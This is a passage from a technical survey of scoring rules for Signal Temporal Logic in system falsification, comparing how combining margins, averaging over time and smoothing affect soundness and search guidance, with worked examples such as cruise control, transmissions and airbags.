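Eddeland and colleagues knew of no semantics that was associative, commutative, idempotent and sensitive, and they conjectured that none exists. They point out that doubling the harmonic sum restores idempotence but destroys associativity. The doubled sum of 1 and 1 is 1, as idempotence requires. But with margins of 1, 1 and 3, combining the first two and then combining the result with the third gives 1.5, while starting with the last two gives 1.2.

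The conjecture is true, by an argument Varnai and Dimarogonas give in a remark. Suppose a rule for "and" is associative and idempotent, and three satisfied conditions have margins a, a and b, where a and b differ. Combining the first two gives a, so the total is the score of a and b. If the middle margin changes from a to b, combining the last two gives b, so the total is still the score of a and b. The rule is therefore not sensitive to the change in the middle condition. The argument doesn't use commutativity, so associativity, idempotence and sensitivity conflict even without it.

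Varnai and Dimarogonas state the conflict for a property they call shadow-lifting, which requires the total to rise with each condition's score at points where all the conditions have the same non-zero score. Later researchers found the same conflict in differentiable logics, which turn a requirement into a score that gradient descent can use to train a neural network. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call it a "no-go result" in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*.

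Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) compared six of these logics in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. None had all the properties they wanted. The logic that multiplies truth values came closest, lacking only idempotence, the property that combining a condition with itself leaves the score unchanged.

A tester therefore has to choose which property to give up. The table compares five rules for "and", all sound and commutative, and gives their scores for three pairs of margins.

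| Rule | What it gives up | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 10 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Additive | idempotence | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Product | idempotence | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | associativity | 1.83 | 1.45 | 3.57 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | associativity, monotonicity | 1.005 | 1.047 | 0.900 |

### Giving up associativity

Non-associative rules have to combine all the conditions in a single step, because combining them in pairs would make the score depend on the order. When every condition is satisfied, the arithmetic-geometric mean, which is one such rule, adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. If any condition fails, it averages the violations instead, counting satisfied conditions as zero.

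This rule is monotone and sensitive for passing runs, but it isn't continuous. A run with margins of 3 and 0.01 scores about 1.01, and the score jumps to zero or below when the second condition fails. A run with margins of 1 and 1 scores 1, so the rule ranks it as closer to failing than the first run, which has almost failed. The rule's designers wanted scores to reflect resistance to noise, and being comfortably within most limits helps a run resist noise.

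Varnai and Dimarogonas designed their own rule to stay closer to the minimum. For satisfied conditions with margins ρ₁ to ρ_M, the lowest of which is ρ_min, it takes a weighted average:

score = Σ ρᵢ wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp( −ν (ρᵢ − ρ_min) / ρ_min ).

The lowest margin has weight 1, and the other margins get less weight the further they are above it. The constant ν sets how fast the weight shrinks. The table uses ν = 3, the value in the paper's experiments. A similar formula applies to failing runs.

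As the table shows, this rule raises the score from 1.005 to 1.047 when the margins change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1. The run has come closer to failing, but a falsifier would treat it as further from failure. If the lower margin stays at 1 and the other grows from 1, the score rises until the second margin is about 1.4, then falls back towards 1. The rule therefore guides the search correctly only when the margins are nearly equal. For two conditions, the error is always less than 10 per cent of the lower margin, but it will still mislead an optimiser that uses only the order of the scores.

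Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any rule with all the properties they wanted must bring the total back towards the lowest margin as the others grow without limit. They required soundness, idempotence and commutativity, and they required the total to lie between the lowest and highest margins, to grow in proportion when all the margins do, and to change smoothly when a single lowest margin crosses zero. Under such a rule, two margins of 1 must score 1. Raising one of them slightly must raise the total, but raising it without limit must bring the total back to 1. The additive rule avoids this reversal because it gives 0.5 for two margins of 1 and climbs steadily towards 1 as one of them grows.

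They intended their rule for learning, where the search tries to raise the score until the requirement holds. In their test task, a simulated robot had to visit each of two small regions within every four-second stretch. They ran the learning algorithm 25 times for each combination of rule and guidance. The guidance came from a controller that steered the early attempts towards the right order of visits.

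With at least weak guidance, both their rule and min/max always led to a feasible solution, and their rule satisfied the task 20 to 25 per cent sooner. Without guidance, min/max succeeded in 84 per cent of runs, their rule in 60 per cent and the arithmetic-geometric mean in 48 per cent. These results come from one task, and the search was trying to satisfy the task's conditions, whereas falsification looks for violations.

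As ν grows, the rule approaches the plain minimum. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* that the rule is associative only in that limit, where it loses shadow-lifting.

### Between the additive score and the minimum

Testers who would rather give up idempotence can choose how much of it to lose. Capucci and colleagues study a family of rules called harmonic p-sums, which combine two positive values as

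( x^(−p) + y^(−p) )^(−1/p).

At p = 1, this rule is the additive "and" for satisfied conditions, and it approaches the minimum as p grows. For every finite p, the rule is associative and commutative, and it responds to both conditions. Combining a value with itself multiplies it by 2^(−1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.71 at p = 2 and 0.93 at p = 10.

With p = 2, margins of 3 and 1 score 0.95. The score falls to 0.89 if the margins change to 2 and 1, and to 0.90 if they change to 10 and 0.9, so it reflects progress in both of the cases that separated the minimum from the additive score. It can still hide progress, but less than with p = 1. With 100 satisfied conditions, the score is at least a tenth of the lowest margin, compared with a hundredth for p = 1.

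A larger p also makes the score less responsive to conditions far from failing, so the right value depends on which condition the search needs to target. Capucci and colleagues developed the family for training neural networks and for its logical properties, so their results don't show how well it would guide a falsifier.

### Conditions that guarantee soundness

Because there are so many possible rules, testers need a way to check that a new one never gives a run a score with the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues provide a general framework for this, building on a short earlier paper by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*. The framework gives every formula a positive part, which is zero or more, and a negative part, which is zero or less, and adds them to get the score.

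For an atomic condition, one function computes the positive part from the margin and another computes the negative part. In min/max semantics, a margin of 3 gives parts of 3 and 0, and a margin of −2 gives parts of 0 and −2. "Not" swaps the two parts and reverses their signs. For "and", a function α combines the positive parts, and a function β combines the sizes of the negative parts. For "or", β combines the positive parts, and α combines the sizes of the negative parts.

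Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting semantics is sound if these functions return zero in the right places:

- the positive part of an atomic condition is 0 when its margin is zero or negative;
- the negative part is 0 when the margin is zero or positive;
- α returns 0 if either of its inputs is 0;
- β returns 0 if both of its inputs are 0.

The functions that combine scores over time follow the same pattern. Those that act as "and" must return 0 if the input at any moment is 0, and those that act as "or" must return 0 if the inputs at all moments are 0.

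The proof is by induction, starting from the atomic conditions. Suppose the parts of p and q have the right signs. The positive part of "p and q" can be above zero only if both inputs to α are positive, which means that p and q both hold. The negative part can be below zero only if at least one input to β is positive, which means that p or q fails. The same reasoning covers the other operators, so at most one of a formula's two parts is nonzero.

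A tester can therefore mix functions freely, as long as each one meets its own condition. The measures that Chen and colleagues tested include these combinations:

| Measure | α, for satisfied conditions in an "and" | β, for violated conditions in an "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Min/max | minimum | maximum |
| Additive | harmonic sum | sum |
| Sum-Min | minimum | sum |
| Sum-Product | product | sum |
| Max-Product | product | maximum |
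| Minimum-only | minimum | minimum |

The framework also exposed an error in a published semantics by Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, which adds up scores over time. Chen and colleagues' counterexample uses the formula "not (x is at least 0 until x is at least 2)" and a signal with the values 1, 3 and −5 at three successive moments. The signal reaches 3 at the second moment without having gone below 0, so the "until" holds and the whole formula is false. But the published rules give the formula a positive part of 8.

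The negative part of "until" adds −1, 0 and −7 over the three moments to get −8, which "not" turns into +8. Under the soundness conditions, the negative part would be 0, because its value at the second moment is 0 and "until" only has to succeed at one moment. Chen and colleagues fix the semantics by replacing the sum with the standard min/max rule.

### Sound measures that give no guidance

The soundness conditions specify when a function must return zero, but they also allow it to return zero in other cases. The minimum-only measure satisfies these conditions, yet its score stayed at zero throughout every search. Suppose p holds by 3 and q fails by 2. For "p and q", α receives 3 and 0 and returns 0, as it should. β receives 0 and 2 and also returns 0, because it too is a minimum. The score is therefore 0 rather than negative, even though the requirement has failed.

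Runs that pass also score 0 if the requirement begins with "always". The framework derives "always" from "until", and the derivation combines each positive score with 0 using a β-type function. Taking the minimum gives 0, whereas a maximum or a sum would leave the score unchanged. Failing runs usually score 0 too, because the measure takes the smallest violation over the whole window. A car that starts from rest and later breaks the speed limit has a violation of 0 at the start, so the whole run scores 0.

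Varnai and Dimarogonas use a stricter definition of soundness that would rule this measure out. It requires a score of zero or more for every run that satisfies the specification and a negative score for every run that fails it. A pass/fail score still meets this definition.

### Multiplying the margins

The product is associative and responds to every satisfied condition. It is also the only rule in the comparison table that keeps passing runs in the same order when a tester changes the units of one margin, because the change multiplies the product by the same factor in every passing run. The product therefore avoids the scale problem in a requirement made only of satisfied conditions joined by "and". An "or" brings the problem back, because Sum-Product then adds the margins and Max-Product compares them.

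The product's weakness is that it does little to favour the condition nearest to failing. Halving one margin and doubling another leaves the product unchanged, whichever is lower. When the margins change from 3 and 1 to 10 and 0.9, the product triples from 3 to 9, while the additive score rises by only about a tenth.

Products over many moments can also become too large or too small for a computer to store. Double-precision numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸. A margin of 20 at each of 237 sampled moments gives a product above that limit, and a margin of 0.5 at each of 1,100 moments gives a product too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues saw such values in their searches with Sum-Product.

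For requirements made only of "and" and "always", adding the logarithms of the margins would avoid the overflow and keep the passing runs in the same order. But a long stretch of large margins could still outweigh one brief near miss.

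## Scoring a run over time: worst moment, duration or delay

Under min/max semantics, the score for an "always" requirement comes from the worst moment of the run. Changes at other moments don't affect the score unless they make one of those moments even worse.

Suppose a limit applies for 30 seconds. Run A exceeds it by 10 for 1 second, and run B exceeds it by 2 for 20 seconds. Scoring each run by its worst moment makes A the worse failure, but adding up the excess over time makes B worse, with a total of 40 against 10.

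| Measure | Run A | Run B | Worse run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | −10 | −2 | A |
| Excess added up over time (the time integral) | −10 | −40 | B |
| Time integral divided by 30 seconds | −0.33 | −1.33 | B |
| Share of the time over the limit | −0.03 | −0.67 | B |
| Longest violation, in seconds | −1 | −20 | B |

The right ranking depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A short pressure spike can burst a pipe, while slight overheating may do damage only if it lasts.

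### Averaging the margin over time

A plain average of the margin isn't sound. If run A stays 20 below the limit for the other 29 seconds, its average margin is +19, although it broke the requirement. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid this by applying the arithmetic-geometric mean to moments as well as to conditions. They scale the margins to lie between −1 and 1. If r(t) is the scaled margin at time t, the score for "always from a to b" is

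- (1/(b − a)) ∫ min( r(t), 0 ) dt, if r(t) is zero or negative at some moment;
- exp( (1/(b − a)) ∫ ln(1 + r(t)) dt ) − 1, if r(t) is positive throughout.

Both integrals run from a to b. In the first formula, moments within the limit count as zero, so they can't cancel a violation. The second formula is a geometric mean over time. For "eventually", the scoring is reversed, so a passing run scores higher the longer it meets the condition.

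A single near miss has little effect on a passing run's score under the geometric mean, whether the mean is taken over time or over conditions, although Mehdipour and colleagues chose this mean to make that effect large. For example, a run with a margin of 0.4 for 29 seconds and 0.01 for one second scores 0.385, while a run with a steady margin of 0.1 scores 0.1 and would look much closer to failing.

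### When the worst moment comes too early

Averaging can help where the worst moment doesn't change with the input, as in the cruise-control runs whose smallest gap comes at the start. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes those 400 simulations in more detail. The lead car accelerates and then brakes, each at a rate between 0 and 3 m/s², with 20 values for each rate. The gap must always exceed a minimum distance, calculated so that the following car can still avoid a collision if the lead car brakes.

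In the runs where the worst-moment score is flat, the lead car keeps pulling away after the start. The mean margin over time, used for passing runs, includes those later moments, so it falls when the lead car pulls away less.

Failures occur when the lead car accelerates hard and then brakes hard. In the most extreme case, the following car keeps accelerating for too long toward its driver's set speed of 30 m/s. It gets closer than the minimum distance at about 14 seconds and hits the lead car at about 22 seconds.

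When the lead car accelerates gently, the mean is misleading because the cars stay fairly close together but never too close. An optimiser that lowers the mean could settle on these safe runs. Ramezani and colleagues mapped the scores without running an optimiser, so their study doesn't show how often either measure would lead a search to a failure. They suggest computing several measures from each simulation because, in their experience, simulating takes far longer than scoring.

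### Stopping at the first failure or looking for the worst

If a search stops at its first failure, either run A or run B would end it, and only the score's ranking of passing runs matters. If the search continues past both and reports the lowest-scoring run it has found, it would report A under the worst-moment score and B under the time integral.

Mehdipour and colleagues measured both stages on the automatic transmission model. The engine speed had to stay at or below 4,000 rpm and the vehicle speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds. The search set six throttle values between 0 and 80, each held for five seconds.

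| | Min/max | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations to first failure | 35 | 56 |
| Time to first failure | 23 s | 27 s |
| Evaluations to lowest score | 107 | 138 |
| Time to lowest score | 49 s | 54 s |
| Time to compute one score | 0.34 ms | 0.41 ms |

The run with the lowest min/max score broke both limits. Its score depended only on the moment when the engine speed was highest, so the vehicle's excess speed after 20 seconds had no effect on it. Minimising the arithmetic-geometric mean led to a run with a larger total violation of the two limits over the 30 seconds. That search was optimising for total violation, so the result doesn't show that the failure was worse in any other sense.

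The min/max score compared raw rpm with raw vehicle speed, so the larger rpm values tended to determine the score in failing runs, while the averaged score used normalised signals. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of averaging over time from the effects of scaling and counting both conditions.

At 0.07 ms per score, the extra computation for 138 evaluations adds only about 10 ms to a 54-second search. A tester could also save every failing run and rank the runs by several measures afterwards, without new simulations. That would show which of the saved failures lasted longest, but the search might have found longer ones if duration had guided it.

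### Averaged STL and early events

Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, use a different kind of average in a logic called averaged STL. Their averaged operators score the requirement over a window that grows from its start, then average those scores. For an atomic condition with margin h, the formulas are

- averaged "eventually from a to b": (1/(b − a)) ∫ M(τ) dτ, where M(τ) is the highest h between a and τ;
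- averaged "always from a to b": (1/(b − a)) ∫ m(τ) dτ, where m(τ) is the lowest h between a and τ.

The integrals run over τ from a to b. Akazaki and Hasuo apply the formulas separately to the positive and negative parts of h, which gives each run two scores.

One of their examples is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Its signal changes from −1 to 1 when it operates. Ordinary "eventually" gives 1 whether the airbag operates after 1 ms or 9.99 ms, but the positive averaged scores are 0.9 and 0.001 respectively. An airbag that operates after 6 ms has a positive score of 0.4 and a negative score of −0.6. Adding them would give −0.2 for a run that meets the requirement, so the two scores have to stay separate.

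For "always", the average measures how early a violation begins, not how long it lasts, because the running minimum can't rise once it has fallen. If the violations in runs A and B both begin after 5 seconds, their negative scores are −8.3 and −1.7. If A's violation begins after 28 seconds instead, its score is −0.67, and B ranks as the worse failure.

Akazaki and Hasuo's search stops at the first score of zero or below, so a new score can help only by ranking the passing runs. One requirement is that the transmission car must not reach fourth gear in the first 4 seconds. The ordinary score is 1 for every passing run. Akazaki and Hasuo add an averaged "always not in fourth gear" from 4 to 10 seconds. A run that reaches fourth gear at 9 seconds then scores 5/6, and one that reaches it at 5 seconds scores 1/6. The score drops to zero only if the car reaches fourth gear by 4 seconds, so the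 search still finds failures of the original requirement.

The table gives the hardest version of each requirement they tested. Each attempt could use up to 1,000 simulations.

| Requirement | Ordinary STL | Averaged STL |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Engine speed never stays between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for 10 s | 45 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| No fourth gear in the first 4 s | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
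| Car stays in third gear for 1 s at some point | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| After each shift, the gear stays the same for 0.8 s | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Speed stays at or below 85 km/h for 10 s, or engine speed reaches 4,500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Before the change, the three gear requirements had only pass/fail scores, which Akazaki and Hasuo give as the likely reason for the large gains. The engine requirement in the first row already had a graded score, and the average adds information about timing. Suppose the engine stays at or below 2,000 rpm at first, then runs at 2,500 rpm from 5 seconds onwards in one run and from 35 seconds onwards in another. Both runs get an ordinary score of 500, but their averaged scores are 437.5 and 62.5, which favours the second run because it came close to missing the target for the whole 40 seconds.

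The extra guidance isn't always useful. When the gear had to stay the same for 2 seconds after each shift, both searches found a failure every time, but the averaged search needed a mean of 42.7 simulations, compared with 27.4 for the ordinary search. With the 0.8-second requirement, each step of the averaged search also took about 50 per cent longer.

### Measuring delay directly

Time robustness measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler introduced the idea, and Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, proved that it is sound. An atomic condition has two scores at time t:

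- forward score = ± the largest τ for which the condition keeps the same truth value from t to t + τ;
- backward score = ± the largest τ for which it keeps the same truth value from t − τ to t.

The score is positive if the condition holds at time t and negative if it fails. The usual min/max rules then combine these scores. The two versions are called left and right time robustness, but which name goes with which version varies between papers.

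Suppose the airbag from the earlier example stays on once it operates. If it operates after 1 ms, it has been on for 9 ms at the deadline, so the backward score is 9. It could have operated 9 ms later and still met the requirement. If it operates after 12 ms, the forward score is −2, because it is 2 ms late.

Time robustness ignores depth, so exceeding a speed limit by 1 km/h or by 50 km/h for the same time gives the same score. It can also give a falsifier no guidance. If the recording ends at the same moment as an "always" window, the last moment has no later one to compare with, so its forward score is 0 and every passing run scores 0. With a longer recording, the score could reflect how soon after the window the condition fails.

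Rodionova and colleagues also note that the time score isn't continuous. A signal that rises slightly above a limit for an instant can split one long period of meeting the requirement into two, which changes the score abruptly.

The result also depends on which events may shift. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, in which all the conditions move together, from asynchronous ones, in which each can move by a different amount. If two robots have to meet, delaying both by five seconds may do no harm, but delaying only one could prevent the meeting. The synchronous score is always at least as large in magnitude as the asynchronous one.

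Masking also remains under time robustness, because the measure still uses minimum and maximum. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which a run violates the first of two subtasks and completes the second, but the first determines the score.

For systems that record events instead of continuous signals, Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, define the margin using timestamps. If a response must come between a and b seconds after a request, with a above zero, its margin is

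min( delay − a, b − delay ).

In an example from Silvetti and colleagues, the response must come 10 to 20 seconds after the request. Delays of 11, 17 and 15 seconds have margins of 1, 3 and 5, and a delay of 22 seconds would have a margin of −2. A request that never gets a response scores minus infinity, so the measure can't show whether the system was close to responding. They tested how well the score reflects tolerance to timing errors in a drone surveillance system and a hospital, but didn't use it to search for failures.

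### Depth and duration in motion planning

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven measures in a planner for self-driving cars. When a car can't obey every rule, the planner looks for the path that breaks the rules least, so this is planning rather than failure search. "Lexicographic" means that the planner compares paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. Every path that obeys a rule gets a violation score of zero for that rule, so the comparison is about how the measures rank paths that break it.

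In one test, a car had moved out of its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The worst-moment score was the same for all 11 candidate paths that turned back towards the lane. A measure based only on time distinguished just 3 of the 21 candidates. In a separate simulation at an intersection, the planner using that time measure drove the car off the road while making way for an ambulance, and the car never returned to its lane.

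Halder and colleagues also object to averaging across different parts of a requirement. If one part of an "and" fails by 100 and the other holds by 0.1, one of the averaging measures gives −50, which hides how badly the first part failed. They propose combining depth and duration within each atomic condition and using ordinary min/max rules for everything else. For a violation of constant depth, the size of their score is

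depth + w × (duration / length of the planning period),

where the weight w sets how much duration matters. Computing this score for the lane rule took 1.64 microseconds per path, against 0.87 for the worst-moment score. Total planning time rose from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

In the 30-second example, this formula ranks A as worse when w is below about 12.6 and B as worse when w is higher. At w = 15, the value used in the driving experiments, A scores −10.5 and B scores −12. The power mean, another measure in the comparison, raises each moment's excess to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. It ranks B as worse with a power of 1. With a power of 2, which the experiments used, A scores −1.83 and B scores −1.63, so A is worse.

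## Smoothing the score so that gradients can guide the search

Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES try inputs and compare their scores. A gradient-based optimiser also uses the score's gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each number in the input varies on its own. The gradient gives all these rates at once, while measuring them by trial would take at least one extra run for each of the thousands of numbers in an image or a long control signal.

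If the requirement has margins a₁ to aₙ, and u is one number in the input, then

slope of the score in u = Σ (∂score/∂aᵢ) × (∂aᵢ/∂u).

A gradient-guided search needs the derivative of the score with respect to the system's behavior and the derivative of that behavior with respect to the inputs. Smoothing helps only with the first. The second is available for a neural network or a set of differentiable equations, but not for a black-box simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say that falsification tools mostly avoid derivatives because of the nested minima and maxima and the complexity of the models. Many smooth measures therefore come from controller design, where engineers have the equations and try to raise the score instead of lowering it.

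### The slope of a minimum

If the car that must stay below both limits has a speed margin of 3 and an engine margin of 1, the min/max score is 1. Its slope is 1 in the engine margin and 0 in the speed margin, so the gradient shows only how to bring the engine closer to its limit. Each step lowers the engine margin, which keeps it the lower of the two, and the search may never discover that the speed limit was easier to break.

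With "or", the falsifier has to lower the larger of two margins. Once that margin drops below the other, the gradient switches to the other. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, met this problem when they looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network mislabel it. They measured the size of a change by the largest change to any one pixel value. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the gradient reduces the first but does nothing to stop the second from growing. At the next step the two may swap places, and the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner replaced the maximum with the sum of the amounts by which changes exceed a threshold, and lowered the threshold in stages.

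### The soft minimum

The usual smooth replacement for a minimum is the log-sum-exp soft minimum:

softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −(1/k) ln( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ) ).

The lowest margin has the largest exponential, so it dominates the sum. The sharpness constant k sets how strongly it dominates. The soft maximum is (1/k) ln( e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ) ).

To find the slope in aᵢ, differentiate the logarithm, which puts the sum in the denominator, and then the exponential, which brings down a factor of −k. That factor cancels the −1/k in front and leaves

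weight of aᵢ = e^(−k·aᵢ) / ( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ) ).

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, print this gradient without the minus signs, which would give the most weight to the highest margin. They used software to compute the gradients in their experiments, so the misprint probably didn't affect them.

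For margins of 1 and 3, the formulas give:

| Sharpness k | Weight of margin 1 | Weight of margin 3 | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −4.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |

At sharpness 10 the score is accurate, but the second margin has almost no influence on it, so masking returns. At sharpness 0.1 both margins affect the score, but it is negative even for a run that comfortably meets both limits.

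The weights depend on the differences between margins, so the units matter. Multiplying every margin by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying the sharpness k by ten. With raw margins of 20 km/h and 600 rpm, the engine's weight at k = 1 would be about 10⁻²⁵². Testers therefore still need to put the margins on a common scale before smoothing.

The soft minimum is associative and sensitive, so it can't also be idempotent. Two margins of a give a score of a − ln(2)/k instead of a. Like the additive score, it can hide progress toward failure. At sharpness k = 1, margins of 3 and 1 score 0.87 and margins of 10 and 0.9 score 0.90, although the second run is closer to failing.

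A common compromise in deep learning is to increase the sharpness during the search, so that the optimiser starts with a smoother function and ends with a more accurate one (*STLCG++*, 2025).

### False alarms and missed failures

At sharpness 10, a run that meets both parts of an "and" by 0.05 has a soft minimum of 0.05 − ln(2)/10, or about −0.02, so the negative score is a false alarm. A run that fails both parts of an "or" by 0.05 has a soft maximum of −0.05 + ln(2)/10, or about +0.02, so the measure misses a real failure.

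The size of the error has a simple limit. Let m be the lowest of n margins. One of the exponentials equals e^(−k·m) and none is larger, so their sum lies between e^(−k·m) and n·e^(−k·m). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −1/k gives

m − ln(n)/k ≤ softmin ≤ m.

The soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum, and it is lower by at most ln(n)/k. This error is largest when all the margins are equal. By the same argument, the soft maximum is never below the true maximum and is higher by at most ln(n)/k.

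For "always" and "eventually", n is the number of readings in the window. With 100 readings per second for 30 seconds, n is 3,000 and the error at sharpness 10 can reach 0.8, so a run that stays a steady 0.5 within its limit would score −0.3. Keeping the error below 0.01 takes a sharpness of about 800, but then a margin only 0.01 above the lowest gets about 1/3,000 of the lowest margin's weight. The same trade-off holds at any sharpness k, because a margin that exceeds the lowest by ln(n)/k gets 1/n of the lowest margin's weight.

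High sharpness also causes numerical trouble. At k = 800, a margin of 1 gives e^(−800), which is too small for double precision, and e^(800) is too large. *ScanSTL* (2026), which describes software for computing STL scores in parallel, uses a stabilised calculation, but extreme margins or sharpness values can break its assumptions. It therefore does not guarantee reliable numerical results for the smooth functions in every case.

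*ScanSTL* also keeps its smooth functions separate from the program that computes exact scores. This suggests the simplest safeguard: a falsifier can follow the gradient of the smooth score but use the exact score to decide whether each run failed. False alarms then do little harm, and the falsifier misses no failure that it simulates. The smooth score can still lead the search to a slightly different place than the exact score would. For a requirement with a single soft minimum, the run with the lowest smooth score has an exact score within ln(n)/k of the lowest possible, so if some run breaks the requirement by more than that, a search that fully minimises the smooth score will end at a real failure.

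### Choosing the direction of the error

Controller designers often want a guarantee from the smooth score itself: if it is positive, the run must satisfy the requirement. Gilpin and colleagues get this guarantee by making every error point downwards. They keep the log-sum-exp soft minimum, which is never too high, and replace the soft maximum with a weighted average:

softmax(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ aᵢ·e^(k·aᵢ) / Σ e^(k·aᵢ).

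An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so using one in place of the maximum never makes the score too high either. The method applies "not" only to atomic conditions, because reversing the sign of a whole formula would also reverse the direction of its error. With this restriction, the measure errs towards reporting violations, so a falsifier may raise false alarms but won't mistake a failure for a pass.

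The weighted average wouldn't work as a replacement for the minimum because it can hide a failure. At sharpness 1, margins of −0.1 and 3 under "and" would average to about +0.03. *STLCG++* lists the weighted average among the usual smooth functions and notes that soundness may matter in some applications. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) proposes a modified version, the sparse softmax, to restore soundness.

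The weighted average has another drawback for falsifiers when it is used as a maximum. Its slope in aᵢ is the weight of aᵢ multiplied by 1 + k(aᵢ − softmax). The slope is negative for any margin more than 1/k below the softmax value, so the measure isn't monotone, and lowering such a margin raises the score. A falsifier that follows the gradient to reduce the score would therefore push the condition closest to failing back towards safety.

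*Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) keeps the log-sum-exp soft maximum and subtracts its largest possible error, which is ln(2)/k for two conditions. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the slopes, so they all stay positive. The table compares the three smooth maxima.

| Rule for "or" | 3 and 1, k = 1 | 3 and 0.5, k = 1 | −0.05 and −0.05, k = 10 |
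|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 3 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Log-sum-exp | 3.13 | 3.08 | +0.02 |
| Log-sum-exp, shifted | 2.43 | 2.39 | −0.05 |
| Weighted average | 2.76 | 2.81 | −0.05 |

The second condition moves closer to failing between the first two columns of scores. Both log-sum-exp versions fall, as they should for falsification, but the weighted average rises. The shifted version is the better choice when falsification requires errors in this direction, although its score is further from the exact one when the margins are far apart.

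### Functions that are exactly zero on the wrong side

Chen and colleagues construct a smooth measure that is sound in both directions. Their soundness conditions require the positive part of a failed condition to be exactly zero. The function x·e^(−1/x) for positive x, and 0 otherwise, meets this requirement and has no kink at zero. They combine it with products and sums instead of minima and maxima, and call the resulting measure Smooth-1. It is the only measure in their comparison that is both smooth and sound.

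The function is smooth because it is almost flat near zero. Its slope is 0.96 at a margin of 3 but 0.0005 at a margin of 0.1, so the gradient shrinks as the search approaches a failure. Expressing the margins in smaller units would help, because a margin of 0.1 km/h is also 100 metres per hour, where the slope is almost 1. But Smooth-1 multiplies margins, so larger numbers bring it closer to overflow. Chen and colleagues tested it only with Nelder-Mead, which doesn't use gradients, so their experiments can't show whether its smoothness helps.

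### Removing the approximation

*Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), avoids approximating the minimum and maximum. Han and colleagues first show that the error in the measure of Gilpin and colleagues can't be eliminated in general. The soft minimum of two or more margins is always too low, and the weighted average is too low whenever the margins differ.

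They then turn each minimum and maximum into constraints on a new variable δ, which the solver makes as large as possible:

- For a minimum, δ must be no larger than any of the margins. With margins of 3 and 1, the largest possible δ is 1.
- For a maximum, δ must be no larger than some weighted average of the margins, and the solver chooses the weights. With margins of 3 and 1, it gets the largest δ by giving all the weight to the first margin, so δ is 3.

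These constraints have no kinks, and the best δ equals the exact score, so there is no sharpness parameter to tune. A minimum over m margins adds about m variables and a maximum about 2m, so the problem grows in proportion to the size of the formula. In the reported simulations, the running time was comparable to the older measure's in most cases, and the solutions were better.

A falsifier could use this method by negating the requirement and searching for a run that satisfies the negation. "Always below 120" becomes "at some moment above 120", and the solver's weights select the moment. But the solver needs the system's equations as constraints, so the method doesn't work with black-box simulators. The reformulated problem is still hard, and Han and colleagues don't guarantee that a solver will find the best solution.

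### The flaw in smooth cumulative robustness

A measure can be unsound for reasons unrelated to smoothing. In *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) wanted controllers that reach a goal early and stay there. Their "eventually" operator sums the margin over every moment when the condition holds, instead of taking the margin at the best moment. They keep the positive and negative parts separate so they don't cancel, and state that a positive part above zero guarantees that the run satisfies the requirement.

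Chen and colleagues contradict this with a counterexample, a false "not until" formula whose positive part of 8 and negative part of −1 give a whole score of +7. The error comes from a sum over time. Jeannin and colleagues describe a version that uses ordinary minima and maxima but still contains this sum, so increasing the sharpness can't remove the error.

Haghighi and colleagues nearly noticed the problem. They write that no soundness theorem covers the negative part, and they exclude formulas containing "not eventually". But they don't exclude "not until", even though "not" swaps the positive and negative parts of any formula. The min/max repair that Chen and colleagues propose restores soundness but makes the score non-smooth again.

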